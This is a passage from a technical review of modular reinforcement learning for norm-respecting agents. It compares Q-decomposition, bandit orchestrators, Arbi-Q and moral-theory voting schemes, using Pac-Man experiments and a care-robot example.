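The remedy is to replace each component's maximum with its Q-value for a*, the action that the arbiter would choose in the next state. The first component's target becomes r₁ + γQ₁(s′, a*), and the second's changes in the same way. Adding them gives

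r₁ + r₂ + γ[Q₁(s′, a*) + Q₂(s′, a*)].

The arbiter chooses a* to maximise the sum, so the bracket now correctly contains the maximum of the sum. In the two-goal example, if the arbiter would pursue the first goal next, waiting has a value of 0.9 for the first component and 0 for the second, so the agent acts. If the arbiter's current policy is to wait forever, waiting has a value of 0 for both components, so the agent still acts.

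An older algorithm, Sarsa, does nearly the same thing by using the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that Q-decomposition reaches the globally optimal policy if every component learns with Sarsa, whereas Q-learning in the components leads to suboptimal behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this error in Q-learning the "illusion of control" and avoids it by training its moral theories with a variant of Sarsa.

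The optimum here maximizes the sum of the rewards, so it is only useful if the rewards share a scale. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested this with a simulated rabbit that had one component for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. They scored the rabbit separately on eating and staying alive. When they multiplied the wolf component's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the Sarsa-trained rabbit settled at a lower score. Training the components together therefore corrects their assumptions about the future but does not make their reward scales comparable. Simpkins and Isbell addressed this by adding an orchestrator with a separate reward. Rescaling did not hurt its performance, but somebody had to write the extra reward.

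### Results in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compare three ways of training the components, which differ in the future actions they assume. Egocentric planning assumes that the component will choose every later action, as in Q-learning. Empathic planning assumes that the arbiter will choose them, and agnostic planning assumes that they will be random. Agnostic planning cannot produce attractors, because all the components assume the same random policy, but it makes the agent too cautious near danger. The agent would avoid crossing a bridge, since random steps there would often lead to a fall. A care robot might stay out of the lounge, because a robot moving at random there would often block the television.

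The team tested these methods in Pac-Boy, a game in which the agent collects fruit in a maze while two ghosts move at random. Each piece of fruit earns 1 point and each contact with a ghost subtracts 10. Each possible fruit location had its own component, as did each ghost. The whole game has about 10²⁸ states, but a fruit component only had to track which of 76 positions the agent was in and whether its own fruit was still there.

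With γ = 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. The agnostic agent did better but rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent learned a near-optimal policy. An egocentric agent with γ = 0.4 did too, and it learned slightly faster and tended to finish the game about 20 turns sooner. Laroche and colleagues calculate that an agent in this maze can only get stuck in an attractor if γ is above 0.5, so a low γ is an alternative to training the components together.

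But a low γ also makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.4, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.01% of its value, compared with 35% at γ = 0.9. An agent that has to respect norms will often meet delayed consequences, such as a resident who complains after the robot has left the room, and a low γ would give most of them almost no weight. When the team added random noise to the rewards, the empathic agent did better than the egocentric one even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

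Pac-Boy is an easy case in that its designers split up a single game score, so the components' rewards had a common scale from the start. It also shows a weakness of empathic planning. Laroche and colleagues prove that empathic planning reaches the global optimum when every component observes the full state. A component that observes only its own fruit has to guess what the arbiter will do, and the proof no longer applies, although training converged in all their experiments.

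### What the builder gives up

An engineer who wants correct values therefore can't train the components in complete isolation and add them up afterwards. The components can still have separate rewards, and they don't necessarily need new data, so the care home could reuse its old recordings. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, when an agent ranks its objectives, a component can learn its values under the arbiter's policy from experience collected by a different policy.

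The values depend on the rest of the agent, though. If the household adds a norm about noise at night, the robot will behave differently, and the meal component's Q-values will be out of date even though nobody has changed the meal reward. Adjusting the weights has the same effect. This makes it less appealing to keep a stock of separate policies and recombine them as needs change.

Separate training is safe in a few cases. Laroche and colleagues call a component progressive if, in every state, none of its actions is worse than losing a turn by doing nothing, that is, if Q(s, a) ≥ γ max Q(s, a′) for every action a. If all the components are progressive, there are no attractors, although the agent may still be suboptimal. Scheduling can satisfy this condition when each component is responsible for progress on one job, because work on another job only delays its own. Navigation doesn't, since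 a step in the wrong direction is worse than standing still. A component that penalises an avoidable act is never progressive either. For example, crossing in front of the television has a value of −8 under the norm component, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The condition therefore excludes most of the components a designer would want in a norm-following agent.

Separately trained Q-values can also be summed exactly when γ is 0, as *Lever* (2026) does in one of its settings, because they then contain no assumptions about the future. Another exception is tasks that consist of reaching certain goals. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that learns separately to collect red objects and to collect keys. The agent can then collect red keys without more training by taking the lower of the two values for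 each action. This method requires special value functions that penalise reaching unintended goals, and *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee of optimality assumes a deterministic environment. The method also suits norms about where the agent ends up better than norms about how it gets there, such as the television rule.

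### Recent remedies

Some newer methods keep more of the components' independence. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) builds on generalised policy improvement. Each component stores its policy's feature expectations after every possible action. An engineer can weight these to get that policy's Q-values under the combined reward. For each action, the arbiter takes the highest Q-value across the components, then chooses the action with the highest result. In the two-goal example, going for a goal scores 1 and waiting scores 0.9, because each figure now describes a single future that could happen. With exact values, the composed agent does at least as well as its best component.

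The combined policy may still fall short of the optimum, so Alegre and colleagues also train a policy for the arbiter, which changes the weights on the features from state to state. They prove that their algorithm finds a set of components and an arbiter that are optimal for any weighted sum of the features. In a simulated mining task with three features, two or three components were enough for near-optimal results. Most of the joint training now takes place in the arbiter, which used half of the agent's practice. The components must also share a list of features, which a norm reward learned by a neural network does not provide.

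Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, instead train all the components together. At regular intervals, the components bid for control, and bids reduce their rewards. A component's bid depends on the difference between its expected reward if it wins control and its expected reward if another component wins, so it has to learn the value of not having control. In a simulated shelter where a robot fed cats before they wandered off, the score was the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The better of two auction designs scored 72.5, while the best agent trained as a single policy scored −14.2. The system also continued to work with 14 cats after training with eight. But all the components had the same kind of objective, with rewards on the same scale. Multiplying one component's rewards by 10 would also multiply what it gains from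 control, so incomparable scales would distort the auction too.

*World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) leaves the component policies unchanged and ignores their Q-values. A learned model of the environment predicts where each policy would lead over the next few steps. A single value function scores the predicted states, and the agent follows the policy with the best score for a short time before comparing them again. Across 18 sets of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate from 44%, for the best single policy on each set, to 58%. When three of the policies were scored by their own value functions instead, the agent kept choosing the one with the most optimistic estimates and did significantly worse on 14 of the 18 sets.

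This is the strongest recent evidence that engineers can combine policies without retraining them. But all the policies in the experiment pursued the same goal, so the shared value function only had to measure progress towards it. To combine a meal policy with a norm policy, that function would also have to specify how much a hot meal is worth relative to a blocked television.

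## Switching between policies with a learned orchestrator

Noothigattu and colleagues built an orchestrator that chooses between a task policy, trained on an explicit reward, and a norm policy, trained on a reward inferred from demonstrations. They treated this choice as a bandit problem.

### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

Bandit problems are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines, called arms, with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible. Playing the machine with the best record brings in money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information, called the context, before each play, and the best machine depends on it.

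Online recommendation is a typical use of bandit algorithms, with each possible recommendation as an arm. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018), several of the same researchers built a recommender that balances what it learns while making recommendations against a policy learned from examples of good and bad behaviour. The orchestrator instead uses whole policies as its arms.

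Thompson sampling is a way of deciding which arm to try. The algorithm assumes that each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context, and it keeps a probability distribution over the weights for each arm. At each step it draws one set of weights per arm from these distributions and plays the arm with the highest expected reward under those weights. An arm with little data has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws very high weights for it and plays it. As the data accumulate, the distributions narrow and the algorithm plays the better arm nearly every time.

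When the context is just the number 1, the algorithm keeps a count B, which starts at 1, and a total f, which starts at 0. After each play it adds 1 to B and the reward to f, then estimates the arm's reward as f/B. If an arm always pays 5, the estimate is 2.5 after one play, 4.5 after nine and 4.95 after 99. The standard deviation of the draws is inversely proportional to the square root of B, so after 99 plays it is a tenth of its starting value. When the context contains more numbers, B becomes a matrix and f a vector, but the update works the same way.

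### The orchestrator's training loop

Noothigattu and colleagues train the two component policies first and then leave them unchanged. Each step of the orchestrator's training goes as follows.

1. The orchestrator reads the context, a short list of numbers describing the current state.
2. It draws a set of weights for each policy.
3. It uses these weights to predict a reward for each policy, and gives control to the policy with the higher prediction.
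4. That policy acts, and the environment moves to a new state s′.
5. The orchestrator receives the task reward for the step, r_R, and calculates the norm reward, r_C, from the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produced.
6. It combines them into a single training reward, r = λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)].
7. It updates its distribution for the policy that acted, and leaves the other one alone.

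Here V_R(s′) is the value of the new state under the task policy, and V_C(s′) is its value under the norm policy. An agent in a maze needs these terms because a move that earns nothing now may bring it next to a ghost. An ordinary bandit has no such terms because playing one machine does not change the rewards available on the next play.

In the meal round, with the original rewards and γ = 0.5, the lounge is worth 8 to the meal policy and 0 to the norm policy. Under the meal policy, the robot cuts across, so the bracket for the norm is −6 and the bracket for the task is 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 16. Under the norm policy, the robot goes round, and the brackets are 0 and 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. At λ = 0.5, the orchestrator receives 5 for choosing the meal policy and 3.5 for choosing the norm policy, so it learns to choose the meal policy, and the robot blocks the television. At λ = 0.7, it receives 0.6 and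 2.1, so it learns to choose the norm policy, and the robot goes round.

The two value terms are inconsistent because V_R assumes that the task policy will control every later step, while V_C assumes that the norm policy will. The same mistake makes the sum of separately trained Q-values too high. It does less damage here because the orchestrator can choose only actions that one of its components proposes, so the robot will not get stuck waiting in the kitchen (an attractor) if neither policy proposes waiting. The training reward can still make a risky step look better than it is, because V_C assumes that the norm policy will take over afterwards.

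### The Pac-Man experiment

In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze eating dots while two ghosts roam. It earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. Two special dots, called capsules, make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames. Scared ghosts move at half speed, and the agent can eat them for 200 points each. The maze has 97 dots, and the agent can eat each ghost at most twice, so a perfect game scores no more than about 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

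The hidden norm was not to eat ghosts. The researchers produced the demonstrations without human players, by training an agent on the game score minus 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then making it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. They recorded 100 games and ran IRL on them with four features: dots eaten, winning, ghosts eaten and losing. The table shows the resulting weights before and after rescaling them to the same total size as the game's rewards.

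| Event | Game reward | Learned weight (thousandths) | Learned weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.84 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 55.07 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −970.59 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 | −225 |

Over 100 games, the task policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best game of 2,144. The norm policy, trained on the learned weights alone, averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

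The norm policy therefore scored within about 100 points of the maximum possible without eating ghosts. It played well because its demonstrator was an expert and because the learned weights also reward eating dots and winning, so the orchestrator could add very little. One of the main arguments for combining policies is that demonstrators may know the norms but not how to earn reward. An experiment with an expert demonstrator cannot test that argument.

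### The tipping point

For each of many values of λ, the researchers trained an orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was 0.22 or more.

A simplified calculation that counts only the immediate reward for eating a ghost explains roughly where this change happens. That reward is +200 for the task and −930 for the norm, and the two cancel out when 200(1 − λ) = 930λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.18. Eating a ghost raises the orchestrator's reward when λ is below this value and lowers it when λ is above.

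The actual tipping point is somewhat higher. At λ = 0.215, the immediate rewards of eating a ghost come to about −43, yet the agent still ate ghosts. A likely but untested reason is that the two value terms are inconsistent. As Pac-Man closes in on a scared ghost, V_R rises because the task policy would eat it, while V_C hardly falls because the norm policy would turn away. The orchestrator is therefore rewarded for the chase but penalized for the violation only on the last step.

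The threshold also depends on how the researchers rescaled the weights. They matched the sum of the weights' absolute values. If they had matched the square root of the sum of squares, which is just as common, a ghost would be worth −713 to the norm and the threshold would be 0.22. This arbitrary choice moves the threshold by about a quarter, which matters more than the fact that 0.22 is inside the observed range.

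The abrupt change means that λ offers little trade-off in this game. Every ghost carries the same penalty, so eating one is either worth it or not, and a designer can't use λ to get an agent that eats a ghost only in an emergency. But any value from 0.22 upwards gives an agent that respects the norm, so a designer can pick λ by hand with plenty of room for error. A care robot with dozens of norms of varying seriousness would probably have a different threshold for each, and a single λ would have to suit them all. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning λ from demonstrations, but leave this to future work.

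### When the orchestrator switches

For moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to start each game with the task policy, switch to the norm policy once Pac-Man ate a capsule, and switch back when the ghosts were no longer scared. The researchers call this very intuitive, since Pac-Man can be greedy when there is no ghost to eat and should be careful when there is.

The behaviour is sensible, but the orchestrator's context made it easy to learn. The context had only two numbers, a constant 1 and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Each policy's predicted reward is a weighted sum of these, so the difference between the two predictions is a linear function of the distance and can change sign at most once. The orchestrator could therefore learn only to use one policy throughout, or to use one when a scared ghost is near and the other when it is not. The researchers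 say they deliberately kept the context small to demonstrate this behaviour.

The IRL stage had similar help. One of its four features was the number of ghosts eaten, so the algorithm only had to learn that eating ghosts was bad and how bad. It did not have to do the hard part of learning an unwritten norm, which is finding out what to measure. The equivalent in the care home would be to give the robot one sensor that detects when it is blocking the television and another that measures how close it is to doing so.

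The orchestrator can also switch too late. According to the 2018 paper, the norm is in no danger while no ghost is scared, but *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) describes a counterexample. If Pac-Man and a ghost approach a capsule from perpendicular directions, Pac-Man eats the capsule and then the ghost. No ghost was scared when the orchestrator chose a policy, so the task policy would have been in control. Pac-Man can also get trapped between two scared ghosts and have to eat one, and by then switching to the norm policy doesn't help. Similarly, a meal policy could take the robot to a spot in the lounge from which every way out passes in front of the television.

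To prevent this, the orchestrator would need a context that includes early signs of trouble, such as the distance to the nearest capsule. It would also need a value term that accounts for which policy will be in control next.

### Later tests of the same norm

Later researchers kept the game and the norm but tended to replace the orchestrator. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses the same maze and writes the norm down as a rule. Before each move, a program called a normative supervisor removes the actions that would break the rule, and a policy trained only on the game score picks from the rest. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor allows those that break the rules least. Hatschka and colleagues used a different logic program for the same job.

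Neufeld and colleagues also ran two policies without a norm. One could tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to hunt the scared ones. The other could not tell them apart, so it avoided all ghosts.

| Agent | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Norm policy alone (Noothigattu and colleagues) | 1,269 | 0.03 |
| No norm, recognises scared ghosts (Neufeld and colleagues) | 1,608 | 1.74 |
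| No norm, avoids all ghosts (Neufeld and colleagues) | 1,208 | 0.07 |
| Ghost-hunting policy with supervisor (Neufeld and colleagues) | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Supervisor with the other logic program (Hatschka and colleagues) | 1,217 | 0.03 |

The third row matters most for judging the 2018 result. An agent that has no information about the norm and cannot recognise scared ghosts eats almost as few of them as the agents designed to obey the norm, because it avoids ghosts in general. A low count of ghosts eaten is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a norm. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a situation where avoiding ghosts and not eating them call for different actions, such as when Pac-Man can safely walk beside a scared ghost.

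This norm does not need two policies either. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained single neural-network policies on the game score minus a fixed penalty for each ghost eaten. In a smaller maze, these policies ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with about 3.7 for policies trained without the penalty. The researchers had to know the norm to write the penalty, but in the 2018 design, IRL had already supplied a penalty before the orchestrator was used.

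More complicated norms might give an orchestrator more to do, but they are also harder for it to follow. Hatschka and colleagues tested three rules together. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. With these rules in the logic program, Pac-Man ate 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and scored 1,204 on average. They say it is unclear how policy orchestration could enforce such rules, particularly duties that apply only after a violation. The 2018 orchestrator's context has no record of the past, so it could not detect whether Pac-Man had just eaten a ghost. A designer could add that record to the context and train another policy for making amends, but would have to know that the rule exists.

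Neufeld and colleagues also object that the orchestrator doesn't justify its choices. According to the 2018 paper, a person can see which policy was acting and can also read the orchestrator's weights to see that it switches when a scared ghost is near. This partly explains the switch, but it doesn't identify the norm behind it. A rule-based supervisor can record which rule excluded which move. It can also trace that rule to a more general norm, as in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), where the ban on eating the blue ghost follows from a duty of benevolence and a statement that eating the ghost counts as eating a person. These explanations require someone to write the norms down, which the orchestrator was meant to avoid.

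### Comparing an orchestrator with chance

It is hard to know how much the learned switching contributed in Pac-Man, because Noothigattu and colleagues varied λ but did not compare the orchestrator with a simpler way of choosing between the policies, such as a coin toss.

Comparing an arbiter with random choice can expose faults in its components that the arbiter's own score would not reveal. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an agent made of many rules, with an arbiter that follows the rule in which it has the most confidence. On Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-jointed arm must swing itself up, choosing among the candidate rules at random at first beat every version of the arbiter. This happened because the rules came from a policy that sometimes tried less favoured actions during training, while the finished agent always took the top one. After the researchers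 extracted the rules again from the policy's top actions, the arbiter scored −141.77 and random choice −234.26, where closer to zero is better.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), some of whom did the 2018 work, extended it in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. They included a comparison of this sort, though they did not present it as one. They combined a policy that ignores the norms with one that respects them. One of their methods takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, which is the same as tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy acts.

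Their main method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose. The agent deliberates for several rounds before each action. In each round, it picks one of the two policies at random, according to their weights. For each action, it calculates how much more probable that action is under the chosen policy than the other actions are on average, and adds the difference to the action's running score. Older scores fade, and similar actions lower each other's scores. After the last round, the agent takes the action with the highest score.

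This makes a compromise possible. Suppose the care robot can cut across, wait for the advertisements and then cut across, or go round. The meal policy gives these actions probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the norm policy gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Under any weighted average, waiting has a probability of exactly 1/3. The other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so one of them is always at least as likely as waiting. Glazier and colleagues use these same numbers to prove that no weighting makes the middle option the favourite, whereas the deliberation model can favour it, as people often do. For this to work, each policy must provide a rating for every action, not just its best one.

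The researchers tested the methods in 100 random grid worlds, where an agent loses 4 points or slightly more for each move, loses 50 for breaking a constraint and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The deliberating agent took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than the averaging agent, especially when the constraints had a high weight. The "human-like" part of the title has less support, because the demonstrations came from an optimal agent and the researchers had not yet run the test with people. The weights also stayed the same in every state, so this orchestrator does not learn when a norm matters.

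The extension improves on the arbitrary rescaling of the norm weights. Glazier and colleagues start from the known task reward and infer only the penalties that must be subtracted from it to explain the demonstrations, so the penalties are in the same units as the task reward. But the method uses maximum entropy IRL, so the size of a penalty still reflects how consistent the demonstrators are.

### An arbiter with its own reward

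Simpkins and Isbell's algorithm, Arbi-Q, does not weight the components' rewards against each other, because its arbiter learns from a separate reward. They let the arbiter make the final decision because no way of combining the components' preferences can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

For each state, the arbiter keeps a Q-value for each component, which estimates the reward the arbiter will receive if it puts that component in control. At each step, the arbiter selects a component, which then selects an action. The arbiter then uses its own reward to update its Q-value for the chosen component, and every component uses its own reward to update its Q-value for the action. Engineers can also train the components beforehand and keep them fixed. Since the arbiter learns with Sarsa, its Q-values reflect the mixture of policies that actually runs, and it doesn't need the two inconsistent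 value terms in the 2018 formula.

In their test, a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food component received 1 for eating and −0.1 for any other step. The wolf component received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. The arbiter received 1 when the rabbit ate, 0 when it met the wolf and 0.5 otherwise. With these rewards, Arbi-Q and an agent that sums the components' Q-values reached similar scores. Multiplying the wolf component's rewards by ten lowered the summing agent's score but not Arbi-Q's.

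Unlike the 2018 orchestrator, Arbi-Q is protected against differences in the scale of its components' rewards. Multiplying all of a component's rewards by ten multiplies its Q-values by ten but doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value. The arbiter doesn't receive the Q-values, only the results of taking that action.

The comparison favours Arbi-Q in one respect, because the researchers scored both agents with the arbiter's own reward function, which Arbi-Q was trained on. This made no difference with the original rewards, because the adding agent gave food and the wolf equal weight, as the test score does. For that agent, eating was worth 1.1 more than an uneventful step and meeting the wolf was worth 1.1 less. In the test score, both differences are 0.5. After the multiplication, meeting the wolf was worth 11 less than an uneventful step, while eating was still worth only 1.1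 more. The adding agent now gave avoiding the wolf ten times as much weight as eating, and did worse on a score that weights the two equally.

Ignoring the wolf component's larger rewards was right if their scale was arbitrary, but it was a failure if the programmer meant that being eaten is ten times worse than missing a meal. Arbi-Q doesn't use information about how strongly a component prefers one action to another. Even if a norm component has learned to distinguish grave violations from trivial ones, that distinction doesn't reach the arbiter, so it has to be built into the arbiter's own reward.

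For unwritten norms, this brings back the original difficulty, because the arbiter of a care robot would need a reward that covers both hot meals and blocked televisions, and somebody would have to write it or learn it from people. The residents' ratings of each mealtime could serve as the reward, and they would at least come in a single unit. Simpkins and Isbell admit that it is not obvious how to write an arbiter's reward. They suggest asking why the agent has each of its goals (the rabbit eats and runs away to live longer) or imagining the score in a video game.

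A designer who has such a reward could also use it to train a single policy without components. Arbi-Q's remaining advantages are that it can reuse components written by other people and may learn faster. In the rabbit's world, the reduction in table size is modest. The grid has 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, wolf and food. A single policy with four actions needs a table of 62,500 Q-values, while an arbiter with two components needs 31,250, plus much smaller tables for the components. If the arbiter has to use the full state, the reduction disappears once there are as many components as actions, which would happen quickly in an agent with a separate component for every norm.

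## Letting moral theories vote on each action

Arbi-Q copes with badly scaled rewards, but somebody has to write a separate reward for its arbiter. Voting removes the need for that reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman give an agent one component for each of several moral theories and let the components vote on every action. They took the idea from philosophers who study how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Those philosophers mostly compare whole outcomes, whereas a robot takes many small actions, each of which affects the choices it faces later.

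### Credences and choice-worthiness

Each theory i has a choice-worthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which acts as a reward function and scores taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Utilitarianism judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, so its function might subtract 1 for each person harmed. Deontology judges actions by rules, and a simple version might count only the harm the agent itself causes. Each theory also has a credence Cᵢ, which is the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences sum to 1.

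The most direct way to combine the theories is to maximise expected choice-worthiness (MEC) by training a single policy on the reward C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …, where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is the choice-worthiness that theory assigns to an action. As with other weighted sums of rewards, a theory whose values are on a larger scale can dominate the total even when its credence is low.

The trolley problem shows how much the scale can matter. A runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it to a side track, where it will hit one. Under utilitarianism, doing nothing scores −5 and diverting scores −1. Under deontology, the scores are 0 and −1. An agent using MEC diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. A programmer could just as well score diverting at −10 under deontology, which would keep the theory's ranking of the two actions but raise the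 threshold to 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there is no fact about which number is right, because utilitarianism's unit measures people harmed and deontology's measures the agent's responsibility for the harm.

They therefore recommend MEC only for theories that share a scale. For the rest, they propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for every theory. The arbiter multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

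The credence multiplies the votes and not the budget, which prevents a theory from gaining influence when it is split into almost identical versions. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and the credences are 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology. If credences set the budgets, utilitarianism could cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and deontology one of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But splitting deontology into two almost identical versions, with 20% each, would raise its combined vote to 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89, enough to outvote utilitarianism.

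### Why no voting rule is ideal

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, derived a similar result for agents made of several components. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions that an arbiter cannot satisfy together if it has three or more actions to choose from:

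- Universality: it can handle any set of components.
- Unanimity: if every component prefers the same action, the arbiter picks that action.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: making another action available does not change the choice between the existing ones, unless the arbiter picks the new action.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one component's Q-values by a constant does not change the choice.
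- Non-dictatorship: no component gets its way every time.

Majority voting is harder with three actions than with two because the majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three equally credible theories rank routes A, B and C through the care home's lounge. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the arbiter chooses A, closing route B would leave C beating A by two votes to one, so the choice between A and C depends on whether B is available.

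Every rule fails to satisfy at least one desired property. MEC is not scale-invariant. Bhat and colleagues were willing to give up non-dictatorship and proposed an arbiter that acts as a "benevolent dictator", which is the idea behind Arbi-Q.

An agent that picks one theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the credences, and follows its recommendation could eventually act on a theory it considers very unlikely. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends permanently shutting down the internet. If that option is always available, the chance that the agent has taken it passes 50% after 693 steps. Averaging the action probabilities of several policies carries the same risk.

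### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's first rule, Nash voting, treats the theories as players in a game. At each step, every component casts a vote of any size for or against each action. The arbiter multiplies each vote by the credence in that component's theory and takes the action with the highest total. It then deducts an amount based on the size of each component's votes from that component's voting budget. If a component's votes would exceed its remaining budget, they are scaled down to fit, and it has no budget left for the rest of the episode. The components are trained against each other, each to maximise its own choice-worthiness. The rule is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

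The components learn to vote tactically, which causes two problems. Ecoffet and Lehman found the first in a small grid version of the trolley problem, with between one and ten people on the main track. The agent followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each component faced only one decision that mattered, so it gained nothing by saving any of its voting budget, even when one action was only slightly better under its theory.

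Results improved when each episode contained two trolley problems and the components did not know how many people the second would involve. The components then saved some of their budget if the first was minor. A care robot might benefit in the same way because it makes many decisions a day.

The second problem is that Nash voting fails to compromise. In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley and harms only him. It can also divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit everyone on the main track. When there are five people on the main track, utilitarianism favours pushing and deontology favours doing nothing, but both rank diverting second. Nash voting never chose to divert, apart from minor glitches in training.

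Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 51%, and each component has a voting budget of 1, which its votes use up according to their absolute size. The utilitarian component can put its whole budget on pushing, for a weighted vote of 0.51. The deontological component can contribute at most 0.49, whether it votes for another action or against pushing, so it cannot prevent the push. A component with a bare majority of the credence can therefore determine the outcome and gains nothing from compromise. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained components without advance information about which theory they would face, the agent occasionally chose to divert.

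Nash voting is also hard to train. It never converged in a series of double trolley problems, and Ecoffet and Lehman could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. They also worry that one component might steer the agent into situations that force the others to use up their budgets, though they did not test for this.

### Variance voting

Tactical voting is impossible if the arbiter reads each component's preferences directly from its Q-values. Variance voting does this, after putting the Q-values on a common footing. The score of action a in state s is the sum over all theories of

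Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over the actions available in s. To find σᵢ, one calculates the variance of the theory's Q-values across the actions in each state, averages this over the states the agent visits, and takes the square root. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the votes stay the same.

The rule is closely related to Nash voting. If a Nash voter had to vote in proportion to its real preferences, and each vote reduced its voting budget by the square of the vote's size, the largest votes it could cast would be the ones in this formula, at least when the sequence of states is fixed.

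The table applies the formula to the double trolley problem with five people on the main track and equal credences, assuming this is the only decision the agent ever faces.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, normalised | Deontological, normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
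| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The compromise wins, and would win at any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%. Normalising makes no difference here because both theories' scores happen to have the same spread (σ ≈ 1.7), so MEC would choose the same action. But multiplying the deontological scores by ten would switch MEC's choice to doing nothing, while variance voting would still divert the trolley.

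In the actual experiment, the number of people varied from one to ten, which makes variance voting sensitive to the stakes. Since σᵢ is an average over many situations, a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it. If the original trolley problem is a single decision, with every number from one to ten equally likely, the agent diverts the trolley to save two people only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 84%. The threshold is 57% for five people and 37% for ten.

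An agent that always faces the same two-way choice gets no such benefit. On the meal round, the meal component and the norm component would always cast equal and opposite votes for the two routes, and the component with more credence would win. Doubling the norm reward would no longer change the robot's route, which solves the original problem of incomparable scales. But the robot would also ignore how serious the norm was, unless it also faced other decisions to compare with this one.

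### Training the voters

Ecoffet and Lehman train each component with local Sarsa and call the whole algorithm Variance-Sarsa. They compare it with Q-learning in a version of the trolley problem where a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Lying is acceptable under utilitarianism. Under deontology it is bad, but much less bad than pushing. Lying and then not pushing is pointless under both theories, but agents trained with Q-learning often did this. The utilitarian component voted strongly for the lie because its Q-values were calculated as if the push would follow, and then it lost the vote on the push. Variance-Sarsa agents did this only rarely, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to imperfect training.

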